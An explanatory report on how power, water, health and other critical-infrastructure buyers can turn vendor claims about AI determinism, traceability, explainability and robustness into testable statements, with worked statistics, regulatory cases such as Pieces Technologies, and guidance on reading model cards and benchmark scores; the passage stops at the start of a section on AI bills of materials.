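# How critical-infrastructure buyers can verify vendor claims about AI transparency and safety

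## What operators buy, what vendors claim and what a buyer can see

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger public safety or essential services, such as power, water, transport, health care and finance. Private companies make up about 80 percent of its owners and operators in the United States, according to *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, an article by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. These operators now buy AI in many forms, and their vendors describe the products as deterministic, traceable, explainable, robust or safe. Such a description is an assurance claim, which is a statement that the product has a property the buyer will rely on.

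Utilities routinely check vendors' claims when they buy transformers or pumps. Claims about AI are harder to check because "transparency" and "safety" have no settled meaning across the industry, and buyers often cannot see enough of the product to test the claims.

The stakes are highest in operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. Unlike a fault in office software, a fault in OT can directly affect this equipment, for example by opening the wrong valve. OT also includes building management, fire control and door access systems, so hospitals and banks have it too, even if they don't use the term.

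### How far AI is already in use

It is easier to describe what operators use AI for than to count how many use it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that adoption is outpacing safeguards. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They expect AI to displace human labor gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong.

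The three explain why utilities worry them most by contrasting a bank, where a failed model might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, with a water or power company, where a failed control system might cut the supply. This somewhat understates the risk at banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US regulator of national banks, includes credit decisions and payments among the uses of AI that its examiners should evaluate (OCC, 2026), and a bad model in either could do much more harm than an unneeded alert.

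The most detailed account of AI adoption covers the electricity sector. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, found that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict swings in supply and demand. A utility may build an AI tool itself, buy a product with AI inside, or install devices such as smart meters that carry their own models. Many utilities do all three.

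Large utilities can try several tools on their own test beds, with research institutions as partners. Small ones usually buy a finished product and often lack the bargaining power to ask for changes. Stewart and colleagues expect small utilities to adopt AI anyway, because they fear missing savings. Some turn to other utilities. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for example, built a private generative AI platform, VoltWrite, and now offers it to other rural cooperatives as a secure in-house model that avoids the cybersecurity risks of public ones. Although Dairyland is itself a utility, its security claim is an assurance claim like any other vendor's.

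The same laboratory has surveyed what vendors of grid software advertise. INL's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* describes an analysis of five product types, from control-room systems to outage management, on a four-step scale:

- "Traditional" products show no evidence of AI.
- "Emerging" ones have it planned or in development.
- "Hybrid" ones draw on an outside application.
- "Native" ones have it built into their core functions.

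The laboratory's staff used AI tools to collect the vendors' statements, then checked that the links worked and compared the statements with available documentation. They did not test the products, and they warn that marketing material may overstate what a product can do. A buyer can therefore learn from a "native" rating where the vendor puts the AI, but not whether it works. The laboratory advises users to verify critical information themselves before they buy.

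### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue Model, which stacks its systems in levels from the machinery up to the office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) applies the model to AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, in collaboration with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several firms that sell security products to operators also contributed.

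The agencies published it on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary, so a vendor cannot breach it. Buyers can still draw on its lists of what to ask vendors and how to stage tests.

| Level | What sits there | Example of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Sensor readings that serve as training data for a predictive model |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | A lightweight model inside the controller that flags abnormal behavior |
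| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems and operator screens | A model that detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, the databases that store past process readings | A model that predicts when a machine will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and enterprise IT | A language model or agent that streamlines a business process |

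Wrong outputs have more serious and faster consequences toward the bottom of the table. A maintenance forecast at level 3 goes to a planner, who can ignore it. At level 1 a model may act on the process directly, and CISA and its partners caution that problems there can escalate before operators notice them. Timing is also tighter at the lower levels, where an AI system may be too slow for a control loop even when its answers are right. Stewart and colleagues tie the degree of automation to the consequences of the action. Autonomous protection of the grid, for example, may need a fallback and a manual mode, while customer energy reports can tolerate more automation.

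The levels are also less separate than they appear in the table. OT vendors increasingly build AI, such as models that predict changes in grid frequency, into their devices, and some of these devices need an internet connection to work. An operator that replaces a controller may therefore acquire AI at level 1 without having decided to buy any.

### Predictive models, language models and agents

Most of what vendors now offer is one of three kinds of AI. Predictive machine learning, the usual kind at levels 0 to 3, uses patterns in past data to score or forecast something, such as the chance that a bearing will fail or tomorrow's demand for water. It derives its rules from data, whereas people write the rules for the older automation in the same plants, such as the logic in a controller.

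A large language model (LLM) takes a request in ordinary language and writes a reply. Operators mostly use LLMs at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the OT network. That may change. Stewart and colleagues note that researchers have proposed generative models to estimate a power grid's state where measurements are missing.

AI agents are programs that use such models to decide and act, for example by opening a work order or isolating a computer during an attack. OpenMined lists decision-support tools made up of several cooperating agents among the recent additions to infrastructure.

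The joint guidance says LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can fabricate plausible but false answers. Models have improved a great deal since the agencies wrote this in 2025, but a vendor who cites that improvement in response should be able to produce figures showing how often its particular product goes wrong on the particular task.

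### Who stands behind the product

There are usually several companies between the people who trained a model and the people who run a pump. The model developer trains the model, the OT vendor builds a product around it, and an integrator installs the product and connects it to the plant. The operator runs the product and is responsible for the service. If the sector has a regulator with an interest in AI, that regulator asks the operator for evidence. One company may fill several of these roles, and a utility that builds its own tool fills nearly all of them.

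Knowledge is divided along the chain in the same way. The developer knows what went into training, the vendor knows what instructions and filters it added, and the integrator knows which settings it chose on site. The operator knows the process and is often the only party who could tell that a recommendation makes no physical sense. Stewart and colleagues observe that some suppliers know utilities and are adding AI, while others know AI and see a business opportunity in utilities. They note that a deployment needs both kinds of knowledge.

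Changes also pass down the chain, sometimes without notice. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points to a gap in the North American grid standard CIP-010, which requires utilities to keep a baseline record of their systems' configuration and control changes to it. A vendor's model update can alter how an AI tool behaves without changing anything in that baseline, so the utility's change process may miss it. Evidence the buyer gathered before the update would then no longer describe how the tool behaves.

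### The four claims

Four properties recur in vendors' descriptions, and each has a plain meaning:

- A system is deterministic if the same input to the same system always gives the same output.
- It is traceable if someone can reconstruct which data, model version and settings produced a given output.
- It is explainable if people can get an account of why it produced a particular output.
- It is robust if its performance holds up under unusual, faulty or hostile inputs.

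"Safe" is used more loosely than any of these terms. CISA and its partners reserve it for functional safety, meaning protection of people and property from physical harm. AI developers often use it for other things, such as whether a chatbot refuses to help with a crime. A vendor could therefore truthfully report excellent safety scores for the language model in its product without showing that the product controls a valve safely. "Transparent" is similarly loose. The agencies use it for openness about how a whole system was developed and works, and use "explainable" for individual decisions.

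What the claims mean also depends on the kind of AI. A predictive model with fixed parameters will normally score the same vibration readings the same way, so a vendor can plausibly call it deterministic, but the score may still be wrong. LLM developers usually add some randomness on purpose, so a vendor who calls an LLM product deterministic has to explain how the product handles that randomness. For an agent, even "the same input" is hard to define, because the plant around it has changed since the last run.

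"Explainable" also means different things for different kinds of model. For a predictive model, the explanation may be a ranking of the sensor readings that most influenced the output. For an LLM, it is often a paragraph that the model wrote, which may not describe what led to the answer. Robustness for a predictive model largely means coping with broken sensors and unfamiliar conditions. For an LLM, it also includes resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

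Vendors seldom make these claims one at a time, and official language also combines them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing guidance on trustworthy AI for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the two-page outline that launched this work in April 2026, lists examples of AI systems with features that can improve their trustworthiness, including "deterministic diagnostic assistants" that use AI bills of materials to give traceable, auditable rationales for their recommendations.

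A buyer who sees that phrase in a brochure has at least three things to check: whether repeated diagnoses agree, whether a past diagnosis can be reconstructed, and whether the stated rationale is the real one. The bill of materials helps with only some of this. It lists components, including models and datasets, so it can help establish which model was in the product, but it cannot show why the model attributed the fault to one bearing and not another.

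Another example in the same list is robots and vehicles with "deterministic fail-safe controllers". Here "deterministic" describes a conventional controller that takes over when something fails, and the AI beside it need not be deterministic. The two uses of the word call for quite different tests.

Sheh and Stanley offer these as illustrations and set no requirements. They list harmonizing definitions of key terms among the tasks for the finished document, which suggests that the vocabulary is still unsettled. The document will be a profile of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, meaning an adaptation of it to one field. NIST released the framework in January 2023 for voluntary use and is now revising it. The agency's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), whose title is now the term that some US agencies adopted for AI in late 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note after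 an update on 30 September 2026. A vendor's claim to conform to the profile that autumn would therefore have meant little.

### Four levels of access

How much of a vendor's claim a buyer can check depends on how much of the product the buyer can see. Suppose a water company is considering a model that predicts pump failures, and the vendor calls it deterministic, traceable, explainable and robust.

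If the company sees only documents, it has brochures, test reports and the vendor's answers to its questions. Careful reading can reveal a contradiction or a gap, such as tests run only on pumps unlike the company's, and that may be enough to reject a claim. It can rarely confirm a claim, because the company is relying on the vendor's word unless an outside tester wrote the report.

Black-box access lets the company send inputs and see outputs, but not the model's internals. The company can replay the same hour of pump readings five hundred times to test the claim of determinism. One differing answer refutes the claim as stated, while five hundred identical answers support it only for those readings and the version running that day. The company can also feed in readings from a broken sensor to learn something about robustness. These tests cannot show which model version answered, or whether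 the explanation on the screen is at all related to the calculation that produced the answer.

Logs and configuration fill part of that gap. If the company can see version numbers, settings and the data behind each output, it can test traceability directly by picking an alarm from last winter and trying to reconstruct it. It can also check whether the product it tested is the one it is running. Operators can record some of this themselves, and the joint guidance advises them to log the inputs and outputs of their AI components. But an operator's log will not include a model version that only the vendor's cloud service records, and the vendor chooses what goes into its own log.

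Access to model internals means access to the parameters and code, and sometimes the training data. The company, or a specialist it hires, can then run a frozen copy on its own hardware and check whether the model's stated reasons match what it computes. This is the strongest position to be in, but large models are hard to interpret even with access to every parameter, and CISA and its partners call it an open question whether today's explanation tools are adequate for OT.

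A vendor may be unable to grant the deeper levels of access. Many products call a model that another company hosts, so the vendor itself has only black-box access. It can show its own logs and settings but not the inside of the model, and its promise of full transparency covers only the part it built. A small utility with little bargaining power may be offered only documents and a trial account. It can then hold the vendor only to claims that this much access could prove false.

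## Turning a vendor's claim into a testable statement

A buyer can prove a claim false only if the claim rules out some result, and most sales language rules out very little. Suppose a vendor promises "accurate prediction of pump failures" and the product misses a third of the failures in a trial. The vendor can reply that it meant other kinds of failure, that the sensors were poor, or that two thirds is accurate by industry standards.

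The remedy is to rewrite the claim before testing anything, and to get the vendor to agree to the new wording. The new version has to settle six things. For the water company's pump model they might be these:

- **Quantity:** the share of pump failures that the model flags in advance.
- **Counting:** a failure is any unplanned stop that needs a repair, and an alarm counts only if it came at least 48 hours earlier.
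- **Population of cases:** every failure at the company's own stations in the past three years, with none left out by the vendor.
- **Operating conditions:** the version on sale, with the alarm settings it will have in service, on real sensor data with its usual gaps.
- **Threshold:** at least 80 percent.
- **Refuting result:** 27 or fewer caught, if there were 40 failures.

The threshold has to allow for chance. A model that catches 80 percent of failures would catch 32 of 40 on average, but the count will vary by chance. It would catch 27 or fewer only about 4 times in 100, so that result would be good evidence against the claim. If the buyer and vendor agree on the threshold before the test, they will have much less to argue about afterwards. The threshold should be based on how many missed failures the buyer can tolerate, not on what the vendor's product scored.

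The same treatment works for all four properties. The numbers in this table are illustrations, and a buyer would set its own.

| Claim as sold | Restated claim | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| "Deterministic diagnosis" | Given 200 past fault records from the buyer's turbines, the current version, with its service settings, names the same fault and the same repair in all 50 repeat runs of each record | Two runs of one record that name different faults or repairs |
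| "Full traceability" | For 50 alarms that the buyer picks at random from the past year, the vendor produces the input data, model version and settings within two days, and a rerun gives the same alarm | One alarm that the vendor can't reconstruct |
| "Explainable alerts" | In at least 90 of 100 alerts on the buyer's transformers, returning the top-ranked sensor reading to normal lowers the installed model's risk score more than returning any other reading does | Fewer than 90 such alerts |
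| "Robust in real-world conditions" | When any one sensor at the buyer's stations fails or sticks, the installed model's average error in forecasting last year's daily water demand rises by no more than a fifth | One sensor fault that raises the average error by more than a fifth |

Rewriting a claim often reveals that the buyer and the vendor understood it differently. The vendor of the "explainable" product may have meant only that the screen displays a reason next to each alert. The restated claim requires the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it matches what drove the output. If the vendor won't agree to that wording, the buyer learns before any testing that the explanations may not be faithful.

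### Pieces Technologies and the rate of 1 in 100,000

A dispute in Texas shows what can go wrong when a vendor advertises a precise number without supporting details. Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment, announced in August 2023 that it had produced more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients. It put its "severe hallucination rate" at less than 0.1 percent and said it guaranteed its low rate by contract. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

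Later that year, Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems* gave the company's figure as under 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times smaller than the August figure. The August announcement had also written the rate as "<.001", with no percent sign, so a hurried reader could mistake the two for the same number.

After an investigation, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's office announced in September 2024 that Pieces' metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement*). At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company their patients' data in real time. The announcement didn't include a corrected rate, so outsiders still can't tell how far off the state thought the company's number was.

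Texas relied on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* points out that the state was using a consumer law against a company with business customers. The act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm* (2024). Pieces instead signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance". Healthcare Dive reported that the company's release said this was not a financial settlement. Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its rate. It told HIPAA Journal that the assurance lasts five years and that the state can rescind it after one.

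*The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that the assurance requires Pieces to make "clear and conspicuous disclosures". If the company advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. It must also make sure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the product.

Those disclosures cover the first two items on the list above, the quantity and how it was counted. Any hospital could have asked for them before signing. It could have asked what made a hallucination "severe", who decided, and whether the company counted errors before or after a person corrected the draft, since Pieces credited its low rate partly to human supervision. The other four items would still have been unanswered, starting with whose patients the figure came from.

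The product is still sold in a new form. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in 2025 and built SmarterNotes on its note-taking technology, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

### How many cases a rare error takes

Even with a perfect definition, a rate of 1 in 100,000 is very hard to confirm. If a hospital checks *n* summaries and finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be above zero, because the hospital may have been lucky. The hospital therefore has to work out how high the rate could be.

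If the true error rate is *p* and errors occur independently, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. At any higher rate, the hospital would have had a more than 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

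This 3/*n* rule shows how large a test a claim needs. To support the rate Pieces advertised in August 2023, below 1 in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 summaries with no severe error. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 with no severe error, or about 474,000 if there is one.

Real studies are much smaller. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study in which physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-written summaries and judged none of them likely to cause severe harm or death. The result is encouraging, but it shows only that the rate of such errors is probably below 3 percent. The rate could still be thousands of times higher than 1 in 100,000.

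Checking is also slow. Researchers at UMass Amherst and the company Mendel found that a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, about a year's work for 230 people. A quick look for severe errors alone would be faster but would miss more of them. If reviewers notice only half of the severe errors, the hospital needs twice as many clean summaries to reach the same bound. The same researchers tried an automated checker, which found errors that human experts had missed but also reported too many.

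The rule assumes that cases are independent, but in a hospital or a plant they often aren't. Pieces wrote its first million summaries for about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each. If the software misreads a patient's allergy on Monday, it may well repeat the mistake on Tuesday. A cautious analyst would therefore count patients instead of summaries, and even zero errors across 72,000 patients would only put an upper bound of about 1 in 24,000 on the share of patients affected. Sensor data has the same problem, since a year of readings from one pump covers 8,760 hours but is evidence about only that pump.

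If such a claim is badly wrong, a buyer can often refute it with far fewer cases than it would take to support it. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 summaries would have only a 1 percent chance of containing a severe error, so a hospital that found one would have good reason to doubt the vendor. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a hospital that checked 3,000 summaries would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one severe error.

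When a vendor quotes a very low error rate, the buyer should first ask how many cases it checked, and how. Pieces had many summaries it could check. It had generated more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 54 of those would contain a severe error, and at 1 in 1,000, about 5,400 would. But only the summaries that were checked count toward *n*.

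### How the definition decides the number

"Hallucination rate" has no standard meaning, and two honest testers can get very different rates from the same outputs, for example by counting different units. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, a study of answers to patients' questions about heart failure, counted a whole response as a hallucination if it contained at least one clinically meaningful false or misleading statement. Another tester might count sentences. If 1 percent of sentences are wrong and the errors fall at random, about 18 percent of 20-sentence summaries will contain an error, so a vendor could advertise a rate of either 1 percent or 18 percent.

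The other choice is what to divide by. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely read hallucination rate for LLMs. Its test asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, and tells the model that it is better to decline than to answer wrongly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not answered).

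The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so the formula leaves out correct answers.

The results for Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the most correct answers on the test in late 2026, show how much this matters. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at its highest setting it answered 79 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model got about 12 percent wrong. For the remaining 9 percent it gave a partial answer or none. Three error rates follow from this one set of answers:

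- Its answers were wrong on 12 percent of all questions.
- About 13 percent of its definite answers, right or wrong, were wrong.
- Its hallucination rate, by the company's definition, was about 57 percent, because 12 of the 21 questions it failed to get right drew a wrong answer.

A rival's salesperson could quote the last figure and a reseller the first, and both would be telling the truth.

A low rate also doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the same page, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8 percent. A model can score well by declining whenever it is unsure, even if that is most of the time. That might be the right behavior for a control-room assistant, provided that someone is there to take the questions it declines. A buyer of such an assistant should ask for both the hallucination rate and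 the share of questions answered correctly.

Figures with the same name may not be comparable over time either. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In October it revised the test and removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores though the models had not changed.

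The operating conditions also differ from a utility's. Jackson and colleagues gave the models no documents or search tool, while a vendor's product will usually look things up in manuals. The published rate is useful for comparing the models underneath two products, but it can't replace a test of the product on the buyer's own questions.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Predictive tools raise a different problem because the events they predict are rare. Suppose 10 generators in a fleet of 1,000 are about to fail, and a vendor offers a tool that catches 90 percent of coming failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy machines. Both figures sound good and may be accurate.

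| | About to fail | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises an alarm | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Tool stays silent | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 59 alarms, or about 15 percent, are real. There are 99 times as many healthy machines as failing ones, so even a small error rate among the healthy machines produces many false alarms. The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs, here 1 percent.

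A vendor can hide this without saying anything false. If it tests the same tool on 500 failing and 500 healthy generators, it will get 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, and can report that 95 percent of alarms are real. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the tool is right about 95 percent of the time on the buyer's fleet, while a tool that never raised an alarm would be right 99 percent of the time.

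Whether 50 false alarms are too many depends on what the operator does about each alarm. If an alarm leads to a half-hour inspection, about seven inspections per true alarm cost much less than a generator failure. If it leads to a shutdown, the tool may cost more than it saves. Staff who find that most alarms are false may also start to ignore the real ones.

The number of false alarms also depends on how often the tool makes its judgment. On this fleet, a 5 percent false-alarm rate gives about 50 false alarms a year if the rate is per machine per year, but about 50 a day if it is per machine per day. The restated claim should therefore give the number of alarms per week and the share that are real, both calculated at the buyer's base rate.

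### What regulators have done about unsupported claims

Like Texas, two federal agencies have brought cases against AI vendors over their advertising, though most involved cruder claims than an error rate.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has targeted "AI washing", meaning false or inflated claims about using AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges. The SEC found that Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in machine learning. In January 2025 the agency settled with Presto Automation, which had said that its voice-ordering product for drive-through restaurants eliminated human order-taking, although most orders needed human help. Three months later the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised over $42 million by claiming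 that AI made purchases which contract workers were making by hand. These cases were about whether the AI was doing the work at all, so they offer less help to a buyer whose product does use AI but performs worse than promised.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long required companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. In 2025 it applied this rule to Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In tests on general text, the tool was 53 percent accurate, little better than chance. According to the FTC, Workado had used a model built to classify academic writing, so the company had in effect advertised a result for one kind of text to customers who needed to check other kinds.

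The agency has also brought cases over products closer to infrastructure. In November 2024 it settled a case with Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners. The next month it charged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias.

The FTC has since become somewhat less willing to bring AI cases. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. But that case was about what customers might do with a product, and the rule that advertisers need evidence for their claims still stands.

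None of this does much to compensate a business that bought a disappointing product. A private company can't sue under the FTC Act. The Texas statute allows private suits, but not by businesses with assets of $25 million or more, which excludes many hospitals and utilities. That mainly leaves suits for breach of contract or warranty, or for misrepresentation.

In such a suit, US courts generally treat praise such as "industry-leading" as sales talk that isn't binding, while a specific statement of fact can become a warranty. But many contracts state that the written terms replace everything the vendor said earlier, which can leave a figure in a brochure with no legal force. The safest course is to put the restated claim, with all six of its parts, into the contract. Pieces advertised a contractual guarantee of its hallucination rate, but a hospital could have enforced such a guarantee only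 if the contract defined a severe hallucination and specified who would count them.

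## Reading model cards, bills of materials and vendor questionnaires

Before testing anything, a buyer can read what the vendor and the model developer have written about the product. This takes little effort and shows which of the six parts of a restated claim the vendor can already fill in. But in nearly all of these documents, a company is describing its own product.

### From model cards to system cards

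A model card is a short document in which a model's maker explains what the model is for, what data it learned from, how it did in tests and where it falls short. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people could compare models on fairness and suitability as well as accuracy. They also asked developers to report results for separate groups of people, because a good average can hide a group for which the model works badly. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), their two worked examples were a smile detector and a model that rates the toxicity of comments. A utility is more likely to need separate results for different types of pump or substation.

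A chatbot is a model plus instructions, filters and tools, so a card that covers only the model leaves out much of what the user interacts with. In 2022 companies including Meta and OpenAI began to publish system cards, which describe the whole system. These have become very long. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) runs to 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that indexes 28 cards from nine AI labs. Much of a big lab's system card is usually about misuse and dangerous abilities, which have little bearing on whether a control-room assistant reads an alarm correctly.

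### What surveys of real cards found

The largest survey of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024), analyzed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found them very uneven. Developers most often filled in the section on training, and least often those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 models, which moderately increased downloads, so developers have some commercial reason to document their work.

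*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller review of 100 Hugging Face cards, found that over 90 percent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Over 80 percent had nothing on interpretability, meaning how people can understand the way the model works. The two studies' findings on evaluation seem to conflict. This may be because the smaller sample contained fewer hobby projects, or because a card can cover "metrics" without giving much of a result.

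The companies behind the best-known models disclose less than they could. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall may be partly due to changes in method, since the researchers rewrote many indicators and scored a somewhat different set of companies. But some developers did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

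The three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They may disclose more because business customers ask more questions. A high score shows only that a company discloses a lot, not that its model is good.

Downloadable models are not necessarily better documented. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of such models, an average score of 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A utility that runs one of these models on its own hardware can inspect every parameter and still not know what data the model was trained on.

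These surveys cover model developers. An OT vendor that trains its own small predictive model may not have published a model card, in which case the buyer has to ask for one.

### Reading a card field by field

The original format has nine fields. Suppose an electricity company is considering a model that diagnoses faults in transformers from the gases dissolved in their oil. It could read the card like this:

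| Field | What the company can use | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version, release date, type of model, license | Whether this is the version the vendor will install |
| Intended use | The equipment and tasks the maker had in mind | Uses the maker advises against |
| Factors | Conditions across which results may vary | The company's own sensors, climate and loads |
| Metrics | What the maker measured, and how | False alarms at the company's base rate |
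| Evaluation data | Where the test cases came from | How many utilities supplied them, and whether the model had seen them in training |
| Training data | The faults and equipment the model learned from | The age of the data and the faults it lacks |
| Quantitative analyses | Results broken down by factor | Results for transformers like the company's |
| Ethical considerations | Risks the maker foresaw | What happens if the model misses a fault |
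| Caveats and recommendations | Weaknesses the maker admits | How the model behaves on equipment it doesn't recognize |

No maker can report results for a site it has never seen, so the company has to judge how closely the test conditions resemble its own. Some transformers, for instance, contain a vegetable-based fluid instead of mineral oil, and the same fault can produce a different mix of gases in that fluid. If the maker tested only on transformers with mineral oil, its figures are weak evidence of how well its product works on those with vegetable-based fluid.

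The card may also describe a different model from the one the company will receive. A vendor that buys a general-purpose model often fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on specialized material such as maintenance manuals. It may also quantize the model, storing its parameters at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Either step can change the model's results, and the developer's card won't show the change. Wan and colleagues check whether developers disclose the quantization of the model they serve, a policy on versions and a log of changes. A utility could ask its vendor for the same three disclosures and for test results on the final product.

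### Telling a measurement from an assertion

A model card can mix measured results with vague assertions in the same paragraph. "The model performs reliably across climates" is an assertion, because no result would clearly contradict it. A buyer could check a claim like this invented one: "Version 2.1 identified 338 of 412 faults that three utilities confirmed by inspection between 2022 and 2024." It gives the version, the counts, the source of the data and how the faults were confirmed, so the buyer can ask for the 412 records. A bare percentage, such as "82 percent accurate", is more specific than the first claim but harder to check than the second, because it leaves out what the maker counted.

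Even a real measurement may overstate how well the model performs. If the training data contained the test questions, the model may be recalling answers it has already seen. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training and test data overlapped. Many gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their tests. A utility can avoid the overlap by testing on its own recent records, provided it has never published them or given them to the vendor.

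### One model, two scores

The setup of a test can also change a score a lot. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into simple puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one.

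The setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the model's predecessor, explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. When testers set the amount of reasoning to "low", the standard score fell to 17.5 percent, while the adapted score was still 98 percent.

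The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2 percent. In ARC Prize's *Results*, where the top models' figures appear to come from adapted setups, it scores 97.7 percent and ranks behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Mixing setups can also make comparisons over time misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the standard setup in July, so a salesperson could advertise a jump from 7.8 to 99.9 percent in two months. On the same setup, the score rose to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain.

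Both setups are defensible. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models from different companies on equal terms. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent by changing two settings, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the adapted settings better match how people use OpenAI's products. A utility whose vendor quotes a score obtained with those settings should ask whether the vendor's own product uses them. If the product starts each request afresh, the higher score is a poor guide to how it will perform for the utility.

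### What a bill of materials for AI contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a software product, along with their suppliers, versions and dependencies. If researchers find a flaw in a software library, the operator can search its SBOMs to see which products contain that library. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, also have fields for AI models and datasets, including how the developer trained a model and its limitations.

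The buyer can check some entries exactly and must take others on trust:

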